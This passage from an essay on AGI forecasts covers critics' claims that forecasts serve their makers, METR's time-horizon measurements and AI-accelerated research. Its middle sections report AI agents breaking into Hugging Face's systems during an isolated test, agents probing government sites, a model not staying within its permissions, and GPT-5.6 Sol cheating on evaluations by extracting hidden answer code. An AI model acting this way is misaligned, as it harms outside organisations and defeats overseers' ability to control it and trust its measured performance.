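Defenders of short timelines also reply that the most important difference between AGI and electricity is that AGI could help with its own adoption. A machine that does intellectual work as well as people could plan its own introduction, train the staff and write the connecting software, whereas a motor could not help to redesign the factory. AI companies can also use their systems to speed up their own research without waiting for outside customers. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that adoption is limited by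 how fast people and institutions change. Hospitals and courts will still want evidence from real use before they hand over decisions, and a more capable system does not make that evidence accumulate much faster. The answer depends partly on whether employers can give an AI system an existing job, as they would a new employee. If they can, the comparison with electricity becomes weak. If they first have to reorganise the work around the system, as factory owners did, decades remain a reasonable estimate for the economic effects, however fast research advances.

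## The view that the forecasts serve the people who make them

Brooks, Mitchell and Marcus treat a bad forecast as a mistake, while other critics, many of them sociologists and linguists, look at how a forecast benefits the person who makes it. Claiming that AGI is near can raise money, attract staff and hold off regulation years before anyone can check the claim, even if it turns out to be wrong.

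The sums involved are large. OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Reuters in September 2026 (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*). If doubts about the date of AGI cut the new valuation by a tenth, the owners would lose $140 billion on paper. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). For comparison, Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites an estimate of $252.3 billion for all investment in AI worldwide in 2024.

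### Promises that turn into requirements

Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how statements about a technology's future change what people do in the present. Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that people turn promises into requirements. The book examines three cases. At the chemical company AKZO, expectations shaped the agenda of a research project and protected it. A community formed around membrane technology because of something that might one day exist. High-definition television became a worldwide race.

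Brown and Michael's *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) points out that promises matter most when a technology has not yet proved useful and still needs funding. If funders believe the promise, it brings in money, recruits and respectability, which make success more likely. Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) attributes this point to *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006).

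A project leader who won a budget by promising a result then has to work towards it. A rival who doubts the forecast may match the spending anyway, because missing a real breakthrough would be worse than wasting money alongside everyone else. Governments reason the same way about other governments. The work can therefore continue even if few people still believe the original forecast, and it may produce part of what the promoters announced.

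AI offers a recent example. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, joined President Trump and Sam Altman to announce Stargate, a huge investment in AI infrastructure, and said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that such promises helped motivate the project. Bender also notes that American policy documents appeal to an AI arms race with China, which makes the promise a requirement for a whole country. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, adds that investment on this scale depends on hype and produces more of it.

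But money can only pay for chips and researchers, and cannot make a method work. The national programmes of the 1980s in Japan, the United States and Britain produced no machine with general intelligence. According to the Expectations Network, a scholarly group founded in 2002, early hype often proves vastly out of proportion to the results as a field matures. Still, some promises come true, and a forecast that profits its author can also be accurate, partly because it raised money for the work.

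The effect of a forecast is also weak evidence of the forecaster's motive. Marcus complains that people who wanted to slow the industry down by proclaiming that AGI was near have only sped it up. If he is right, the claim attracts investment even when the speaker dreads it.

Company heads do make the claim in a recognisable way. Barkett compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. One is about a thousand words long and the other about ten thousand, and the two companies compete. Yet both writers deny being prophets but make prophecies anyway, present AGI as the next stage of history, admit risks inside an optimistic story, and imply that their own company is indispensable without mentioning that it sells anything. Barkett concludes that the pattern comes at least partly from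 the companies' position. The comparison cannot establish this, because it includes no essay by an enthusiast who doesn't run a company. An academic who expected AGI soon might well write the same way, apart from implying that a company was indispensable.

### What a vague term excuses

Hanna and Bender go further and deny that "AGI" refers to any particular technology that is about to arrive. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said he has no one-sentence definition. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined it by a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit.

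The profit test is the easiest of these definitions to check, but it doesn't measure intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product that many people want, while a machine as intelligent as a person could lose money. A company that can choose among such definitions can also decide when to announce success.

Hanna and Bender argue that the vagueness is useful because people can set an unlimited future benefit against any present harm. Their clearest example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that nobody should worry about the emissions from AI systems because AGI would solve climate change. Scientists can measure the emissions now, but the benefit has no date, so nobody will ever be able to say that it failed to arrive. Hanna and Bender make the same complaint about wages. The investor Marc Andreessen predicted that AI would crash wages and make consumer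 goods almost free, and Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of computing power as a kind of basic income. In both cases people would accept a definite loss in return for an unspecified benefit.

Critics also say that the promise of AGI helped motivate limits on regulation, such as the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. The Senate removed the ban that July, so the promise influenced lawmakers less than the critics feared.

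Bender has since extended the argument to the term "AI" itself. She writes that it was a marketing term from the start, because McCarthy needed a label for the Dartmouth workshop that would join unrelated problems, appeal to a funder and keep his project distinct from the rival field of cybernetics. She also thinks belief in intelligent machines helps officials avoid responsibility. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would decide public tenders to prevent corruption. Bender replies that if these decisions need judgement, elected officials are avoiding a duty voters gave them.

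This is a strong argument about accountability, but it is only loosely connected to forecasts. A government can use a bad chatbot to avoid responsibility even if nobody predicts AGI. The argument about definitions is also limited. A forecast with no fixed meaning can't be tested, which is a good reason to ignore it, but the remedy is to ask the forecaster what would count as success. Many forecasters now answer that question, and their forecasts can be right or wrong whatever other people mean by "AGI".

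### Why the forecasters can be sincere

Forecasts can serve the people who make them even when those people believe them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every field has selfish reasons to promote itself, but they think that many deep learning researchers believe their own overconfident predictions. In their 2022 essay *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, they attribute this belief to the field's habits and history.

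The field's basic creed is that the same general networks and training methods can solve a new type of problem, given only a new set of training examples. People who believe this have little reason to ask how problems differ. Narayanan and Kapoor think that they differ radically. Transcribing speech is a problem of perception, while predicting who will commit a crime involves events that have not happened yet. We can infer very little about the quality of such predictions from success at transcription.

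Researchers also hold a grudge from the field's history. They had nearly all the core ideas of deep learning by 1986, but lacked the data and computing power to show what those ideas could do. For decades they were told that neural networks would never manage certain tasks, and then they proved the sceptics wrong. When a social scientist now tells them that nobody can predict job performance well, they tend to regard the critic as another uninformed outsider.

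By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, researchers also got used to calling a problem solved once a system scored well in the laboratory, because machine learning had found most use in areas such as online advertising and product recommendations, where failures did little harm. In hospitals and on roads, where one failure can kill, most of the work comes after the laboratory tests. Many researchers also know little about the professions they expect to automate, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare them to an inventor of the typewriter announcing the end of writers.

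They grant that each of these beliefs contains some truth, and the versatility of today's language models supports the beliefs more than their essay suggests. Their warning about the gap between laboratory and workplace has held up better.

The explanation also covers people without financial motives, since a doctoral student with no shares picks up the same habits. It fits well with the financial explanation too. A company that aims to build AGI will mostly hire people who think it is possible soon, and investors prefer confident founders, so sincere optimists can end up in charge of the industry.

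### Criti-hype and warnings as advertisements

Many people who predict AGI also warn that it could be a catastrophe, and critics now treat these warnings as part of the marketing. They most often call this "criti-hype", a term Vinsel coined in 2021 with a different meaning.

Vinsel was criticising critics. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, the writer Doug Belshaw connects the term with what Cory Doctorow calls the "mind-control ray" that Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors, the overblown claim that Meta's technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta controls our minds accepts this claim and changes only its tone. Vinsel was still making this type of complaint in 2024. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he objected that academics who publicly condemn the harms of technology often choose to study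 the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, and neglect those that are hurting people now.

By 2026 the word "criti-hype" had come to target technology companies themselves. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode based on Vinsel's original post, had already attributed such warnings to people who are selling something. The change matters because Vinsel's version also applies to opponents of the industry. Someone who opposes chatbots because they will soon abolish office work has accepted the industry's forecast as fact. Jones himself writes that rogue AI could build bioweapons, which Vinsel might well count as criti-hype.

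Some critics argue that AI companies use warnings about their products as advertising. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who say their product could end humanity are claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026) makes a similar case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Mint's *AI doomsaying* ties the warnings to the public share offerings that the largest AI companies are preparing. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He writes that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future harms.

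The timing of the warnings is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI's valuation was news in March 2026 and again in September, so almost any warning it gave that year came within a few months of a story about its value. Showing that fundraising causes the warnings would require comparing how often companies warn when they need money and when they don't.

The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* offers a better comparison. In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2 as too dangerous, then later released it, and the only result was more curiosity about the company. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model called Mythos to selected companies because it could find security flaws in widely used software. This time there was evidence. Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, which the column itself calls unsettling.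 Altman called Anthropic's decision "fear-based marketing", but OpenAI soon restricted a security tool of its own.

If the warnings are advertisements, they are not persuading the public. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* cites an NBC poll from March 2026 in which 57% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Supporters of the sales theory can answer that the real audience is investors, who may find a frightening product impressive. That is plausible, but it means that public opinion, whether fearful or enthusiastic, would not count against the theory.

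### Who counts as an expert

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that this figure was "not unreasonable".

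An essay in the British magazine Prospect uses the exchange to argue that journalists let the industry define the terms. It reports Bender's complaint that reporters believe people from the industry, whether enthusiastic or terrified, and either ignore outside critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Jones complains that journalists repeat round numbers such as 10% and 20% and seldom ask how anyone arrived at them. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how the promise of imminent AGI sways political arguments about what AI is already doing to society. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that rules built around a fantasy of the future would leave present technology ungoverned.

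The complaint about numbers is fair. A reporter who hears "more than 10%" should ask what the estimate rests on and what would change it. The wider complaint is harder to act on. Linguists and sociologists know more than most engineers about language, institutions and power, but the engineers have used models that nobody outside their companies has seen. Barkett considers this imbalance part of the problem because it gives a few companies the authority to say what their technology means. Interviewing more critics would do little to correct that unless independent researchers could also test the systems.

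Prospect's essay also argues that the right way to answer the industry is to challenge its framing, not its probabilities. That can't be right if the probabilities are anywhere near correct. A one-in-ten chance of extinction would deserve attention however it was framed, so critics who think the figure is absurd have to dispute it.

### What a motive can tell us

Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 30% and then hears a company executive announce that it is coming. If executives would say this 95% of the time when it was true and 90% of the time when it was false, the announcement should raise the estimate only to about 31%. An independent expert who would say it 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false should raise it to about 63%. The executive's interest makes the announcement very weak evidence, but it is no reason to lower the estimate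 below 30%. That would require evidence about the technology itself.

Critics' claims should also be discounted for self-interest. Hanna and Bender's article recommends their book, *The AI Con*. Narayanan and Kapoor say public confusion about AI motivated their book. Jones wrote for Pull the Plug, a campaign that asks its readers for donations. Altman's remark about fear-based marketing was about a competitor. Critics also exaggerate. The AI Now Institute writes that AI companies constantly place AGI "months or weeks away", but the forecasts Altman and Musk gave in 2024 ranged from one year to five.

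Financial interest alone also does not explain many of the forecasts. Simon and Minsky made their predictions as academics, decades before any AI company was worth billions. Hinton no longer works for a company that sells AI, and his answer on *Newsnight* implies at least a one-in-ten chance that extremely powerful AI will exist within a decade. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Coxon had left Anthropic before his shares vested, so he gave up money to deliver his warning. An opinion article in UnHerd claims that the largest sponsor of the idea of imminent transformation is not the companies' marketing departments but effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good.

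Supporters of this view can broaden "interest" to include grants, reputations and the sense of being important. This is reasonable as history, and Bender's account of the Dartmouth label supports it. But everyone has an interest in that broad sense, including the people who said that AGI was a century away, so interest no longer explains why some forecasters choose early dates and others late ones.

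Some critics of the industry have doubts about arguing this way. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* warns that the word "hype" mixes technical questions with political ones. A critic who opposes replacing translators because the software translates badly has no argument left once the software improves, even though the translators would then be in more trouble.

Actions that cost money are better evidence of belief than essays. Jones wrote in October 2026 that none of the dangers the companies had warned about, including loss of control, had come to pass. But in August METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had already reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in breaking into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened in July, during a test in which the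 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios (August 2026) in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic (August 2026), in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, reported that OpenAI had paused training again. Days later Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, cited a newspaper report that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

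Some of this is consistent with the view. The pauses in August were short and followed embarrassing incidents, and a company that stops work because its product is too powerful gets publicity for that power. Fear of lawsuits or regulators could also explain the pauses. The shelved release is harder to reconcile with the view, because OpenAI gave up a new product in the same week that it was reportedly asking investors for $30 billion, and a delay over a model that does not obey its limits is a poor advertisement to the businesses that would use it. Together with Coxon's resignation, the shelved release counts against the claim that the warnings are only marketing. It gives little support to the forecasts of AGI, because a company can sincerely believe that its current model is unsafe to release and still be wrong by decades about when a machine will match people at most intellectual work.

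## The view that measured progress now supports short timelines

Defenders of short timelines say that today's forecasts differ in kind from earlier ones, because researchers have now spent several years measuring what AI systems can do. When Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, he had no series of past results to extrapolate from. Moravec later extrapolated from the growth of computing power, which measures how fast machines calculate but not what people can get them to do. Defenders also argue that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that experts tend to dismiss technologies shortly before they arrive.

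### Difficulty measured in human hours

The best-known measurements come from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Ordinary tests are a poor way to track progress over many years. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, AI systems soon get nearly full marks, and researchers then switch to a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. METR put easy and hard tasks on one scale by measuring how long they take skilled people.

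The procedure is set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of them, which Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes, is to write a program that matches payments arriving from different time zones and in different currencies. Experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then makes six attempts at each task, and software marks the results. From these METR fits a curve for the chance p that the system will complete a task that takes a person time t. In simplified form, the curve is:

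p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the system usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

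Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the results for successive models: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The trend has also passed a test that the forecasts of the 1960s never faced. METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The leading model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, so the trend implied roughly three hours by February 2026, but METR measured twelve. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published her forecasts for that year. A month later she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that those for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

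### From twelve hours to a working month

A forecaster can turn the trend into a date by choosing a target, such as a month of full-time work, which is about 167 hours. That is 13.9 times the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times. The date then depends on how long each doubling takes. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days from the models released since 2024 and 131 days from those released since 2023. The table counts from February 2026 and also includes the seven-month doubling time from the first study.

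| Time for one doubling | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024) | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | June 2027 | August 2028 |
| About 7 months (2019 to 2025) | April 2028 | April 2030 |

A 50% success rate is a low standard for anyone who has to use the result, so METR also reports the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time. For Opus 4.6 this was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, and it would have to double 7.2 times to reach a month. Under this stricter standard, the projected date is ten months later at the fastest growth rate and two years later at the slowest. This assumes that the 80% horizon grows about as fast as the 50% horizon. METR found the two trends very similar, and in May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months.

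The table shows why defenders find the argument so strong. Even its most cautious entry falls in 2030. If a sceptic insists on tasks ten times as long, exponential growth means the date moves back by only 3.3 doublings, which is less than a year at the fastest rate.

Brooks would reply that exponential growth stops. METR answers that its data contain no sign of a slowdown so far, and that they cannot be used to tell where one would begin, because the early part of a curve that will level off looks just like an exponential. This supports neither side, so a forecaster who expects the trend to hold until 2028 needs another reason, such as chips and power stations that companies have already ordered.

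The dates also refer to a narrower achievement than AGI. A system that completes month-long programming tasks might still be poor at managing people or judging a legal case. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some essential skill were a hundred times shorter than the one for software, it would need another 6.6 doublings to catch up, which would take about 19 months at the fastest rate and nearly four years at the slowest.

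### How reliable the measurements are

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and METR called measurements above that length unreliable. Of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, METR had timed people successfully completing only 5 and estimated how long the others would take.

Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. METR's margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the figure doubles every 89 days, month-long tasks would have come within reach in June 2026 if the true value was 66 hours, or would do so in May 2027 if it was 5. Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The apparent acceleration of early 2026 may therefore be partly due to chance, although even the lower limit of 5 hours is above the 3 hours implied by the older trend.

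The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new collection was better, but part of the faster trend came from the change in tasks rather than from progress in AI.

Some systems also cheat. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

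Marcus objects to the scale itself, because it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. Moravec's paradox is a good reason not to apply the time horizon for programming to other work. The objection is weaker within programming, where AI systems do fail more often on tasks that take people longer.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. If they were slow, every horizon is too long. But if every horizon is too long by the same proportion, correcting the error would only make the predicted dates later and would not change the doubling time. To undermine the trend, critics have to show that the error has grown over time.

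Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, tries to show this with records of real work. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, uses figures from inside Google and OpenAI on how often AI systems completed tasks that researchers gave them. He estimates that the systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths estimated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap is unsurprising because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Naam argues that the rest comes from the messiness of real work and that the gap is widening every month.

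His case has weakened in one respect. In September he read OpenAI's figures on research tasks as flat. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update published in November, reports that success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is very rough, since it rests on two points for each month, but it suggests that the systems are getting much better at hard tasks while still failing often on easy ones. Employers who need dependable work will therefore see little of the rapid progress that forecasters see in the 50% horizon.

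OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). People who learn what a system is good at will give it more of that work, and its success rate will rise even if the system stays the same.

METR has since tried to measure less tidy work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new tests for skills that matter in AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks, and progress on those that software can check remained exponential. Models did worse on work that needed judgement. When they were asked to design new tests of AI systems, METR's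 staff considered none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Their test design had still improved somewhat, as METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

This difference probably comes from how companies train the models. They let a model attempt a problem many times and reinforce the attempts that worked, which requires a quick and certain way to check each one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration in several measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that the acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to check. Choosing a research direction is hard to check because it can take years to find out whether the choice was right.

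### AI that speeds up AI research

A second argument for short timelines is that AI could speed up its own development, which would matter even if the trend in time horizons were much slower. If AI takes over part of the work of building AI, the next model arrives sooner and can take over more of it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains this loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

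In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

AI can do a large share of the work on a project and still speed it up only a little. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The code now takes 4% and everything else still takes 60% of the original time, so the project goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the company's newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised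 an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Four METR researchers then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and in November they published METR's own estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of test results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and thought the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

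This is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun, because outsiders with access to internal data produced it, but it has serious gaps. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would give others "a roadmap" to go faster. The case for a lasting change of pace also depends on unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects rapid progress, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with no change in the rate of progress.

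The estimate also depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Naam notes that Anthropic may have been partly catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the frontier, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

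Figures from OpenAI suggest a smaller effect. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch's own figure for the field since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is about a sixth higher, far from double, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. Researchers at OpenAI also credited people with most of the main ideas behind its recent models, although some who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant.

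Even if AI speeds up research, the acceleration may not sustain itself, because researchers use the easier ideas first and each advance makes the next one harder. Suppose that one generation of models takes 12 months to build, that each new generation is 30% harder than the last, and that each makes research 20% faster. The next generation will take 13 months (12 × 1.3 / 1.2), and the intervals will keep growing, though more slowly than they would without AI's help. If each generation is instead 20% harder and makes research 30% faster, the next one takes about 11 months and the one after it about 10, and progress keeps speeding up until something else limits it.

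Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. METR's later report is consistent with that conclusion, since research can go twice as fast while the intervals between advances are still on course to lengthen. But the report does not show that the conclusion will continue to hold. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the following 12 months, although its researchers had little confidence in this assessment and had changed their minds about possible obstacles several times.

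Many forecasters nevertheless moved their dates earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He added that under exponential growth, a small change in the assumed acceleration greatly shifts the predicted date. This sensitivity is a good reason to be wary of large revisions after a single report, especially one missing most of its evidence.

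A slightly earlier joint paper was more restrained. Its authors included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote in September 2026 that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. This is close to the date for 80% success in the middle row of the table. The agreement only weakly supports either date, because both assume that progress continues at its recent pace, and a slowdown would make both wrong.

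### Experts who dismissed what was about to arrive

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team produced one in Chicago nine years later.

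Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, gave similar examples in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Yudkowsky concluded that even people about to build something may believe it is decades away, so the public should not wait for experts to agree that AGI is near.

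Yudkowsky's title refers to an experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those who sat alone reported it, but only 38% of groups of three did, because each student saw the others staying calm. Besides alerting people to a fire, an alarm lets them react without looking foolish. Yudkowsky thought that AGI would have no such alarm and that most experts would go on calling it distant until very late.

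People choose these examples after the fact, which weakens the argument. Suppose experts consider a hundred proposed technologies, of which ten will arrive within a decade. They dismiss five of the ten and 80 of the other 90. A writer can then collect five embarrassing quotations, even though the experts were right in 80 of their 85 dismissals. Learning that they had dismissed a technology should lower one's estimate of the chance that it will arrive within a decade from 10% to about 6%. Nobody has compiled a full list of this kind for real technologies, so we cannot tell from the anecdotes how often experts are wrong.

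Rutherford was also right about the methods he knew, since bombarding atoms with particles used far more energy than it released. But he wrongly treated the limits of one method as the limits of all methods, as Dreyfus did with the programs of the 1960s. Yudkowsky's examples show that AGI could still arrive early when an expert dismisses the possibility. This is a reason to prepare but not evidence of when AGI will arrive, and Yudkowsky did not claim that the examples proved it was close. The examples also raise a problem for the argument from trends, since confident dates are hard to trust in a field whose leaders could not see two years ahead.

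The journalist Dylan Matthews relied on such dismissals and later regretted it. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists and was dismayed by how much they talked about the risks of AI. He wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could help the world's poorest people. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he says it is now "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

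Matthews attributes the mistake to two habits of thought. He assumed that if AI would matter so much, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding, but they turned out to be worse at prediction than he had thought, or less interested in it. He was also biased against anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but imagining a machine that could outsmart people took too many leaps. The case for AI in 2015 depended mostly on abstract reasoning and extrapolation, which he admits worked "shockingly well".

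Matthews now has much more trust in the people who were worried about AI in 2015. One of his examples is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 report by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews says actual investment is on course to reach $650 billion to $700 billion.

An admission of error by a former critic carries more weight than another prediction from an enthusiast, although Matthews now works for the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on the risks of AI. His evidence also supports some claims better than others. The people he met in 2015 were right that AI would soon become very important, and several of them helped to make it so, including one who co-founded Anthropic and another who shaped the personality of its model Claude. Matthews says they disagreed about how dangerous AI was, and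 he credits them mostly with being open to the possibility that it would improve quickly. He remains very sceptical of predictions that the economy will grow by 30% a year, and he cites the Extropians, a group of futurists active in the 1990s, as a case where similar speculation went badly wrong.

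## The dispute over speculating about the distant future

When Matthews dismissed the risks of AI in 2015, he shared a distrust of futurism that is common among academics and older than the argument about AI. Critics say that people who speculate about the distant future seldom answer for their mistakes, and that imagined problems distract from real ones. Defenders reply that ignoring a possibility is also a guess about the future.

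### How futurism got its reputation

After the Second World War, American military planners had to prepare for a nuclear war, which had no precedent, so they paid researchers to imagine one. Many of these researchers worked at RAND, the organisation that later hired Dreyfus. One of them, Herman Kahn, wrote detailed scenarios of nuclear war and left in 1961 to co-found the Hudson Institute, which studied the future more broadly. In the early 1970s planners at the oil company Shell adapted scenarios for business. Peter Schwartz, who later led that work, co-founded the Global Business Network in 1987, which sold scenario exercises to companies and government agencies.

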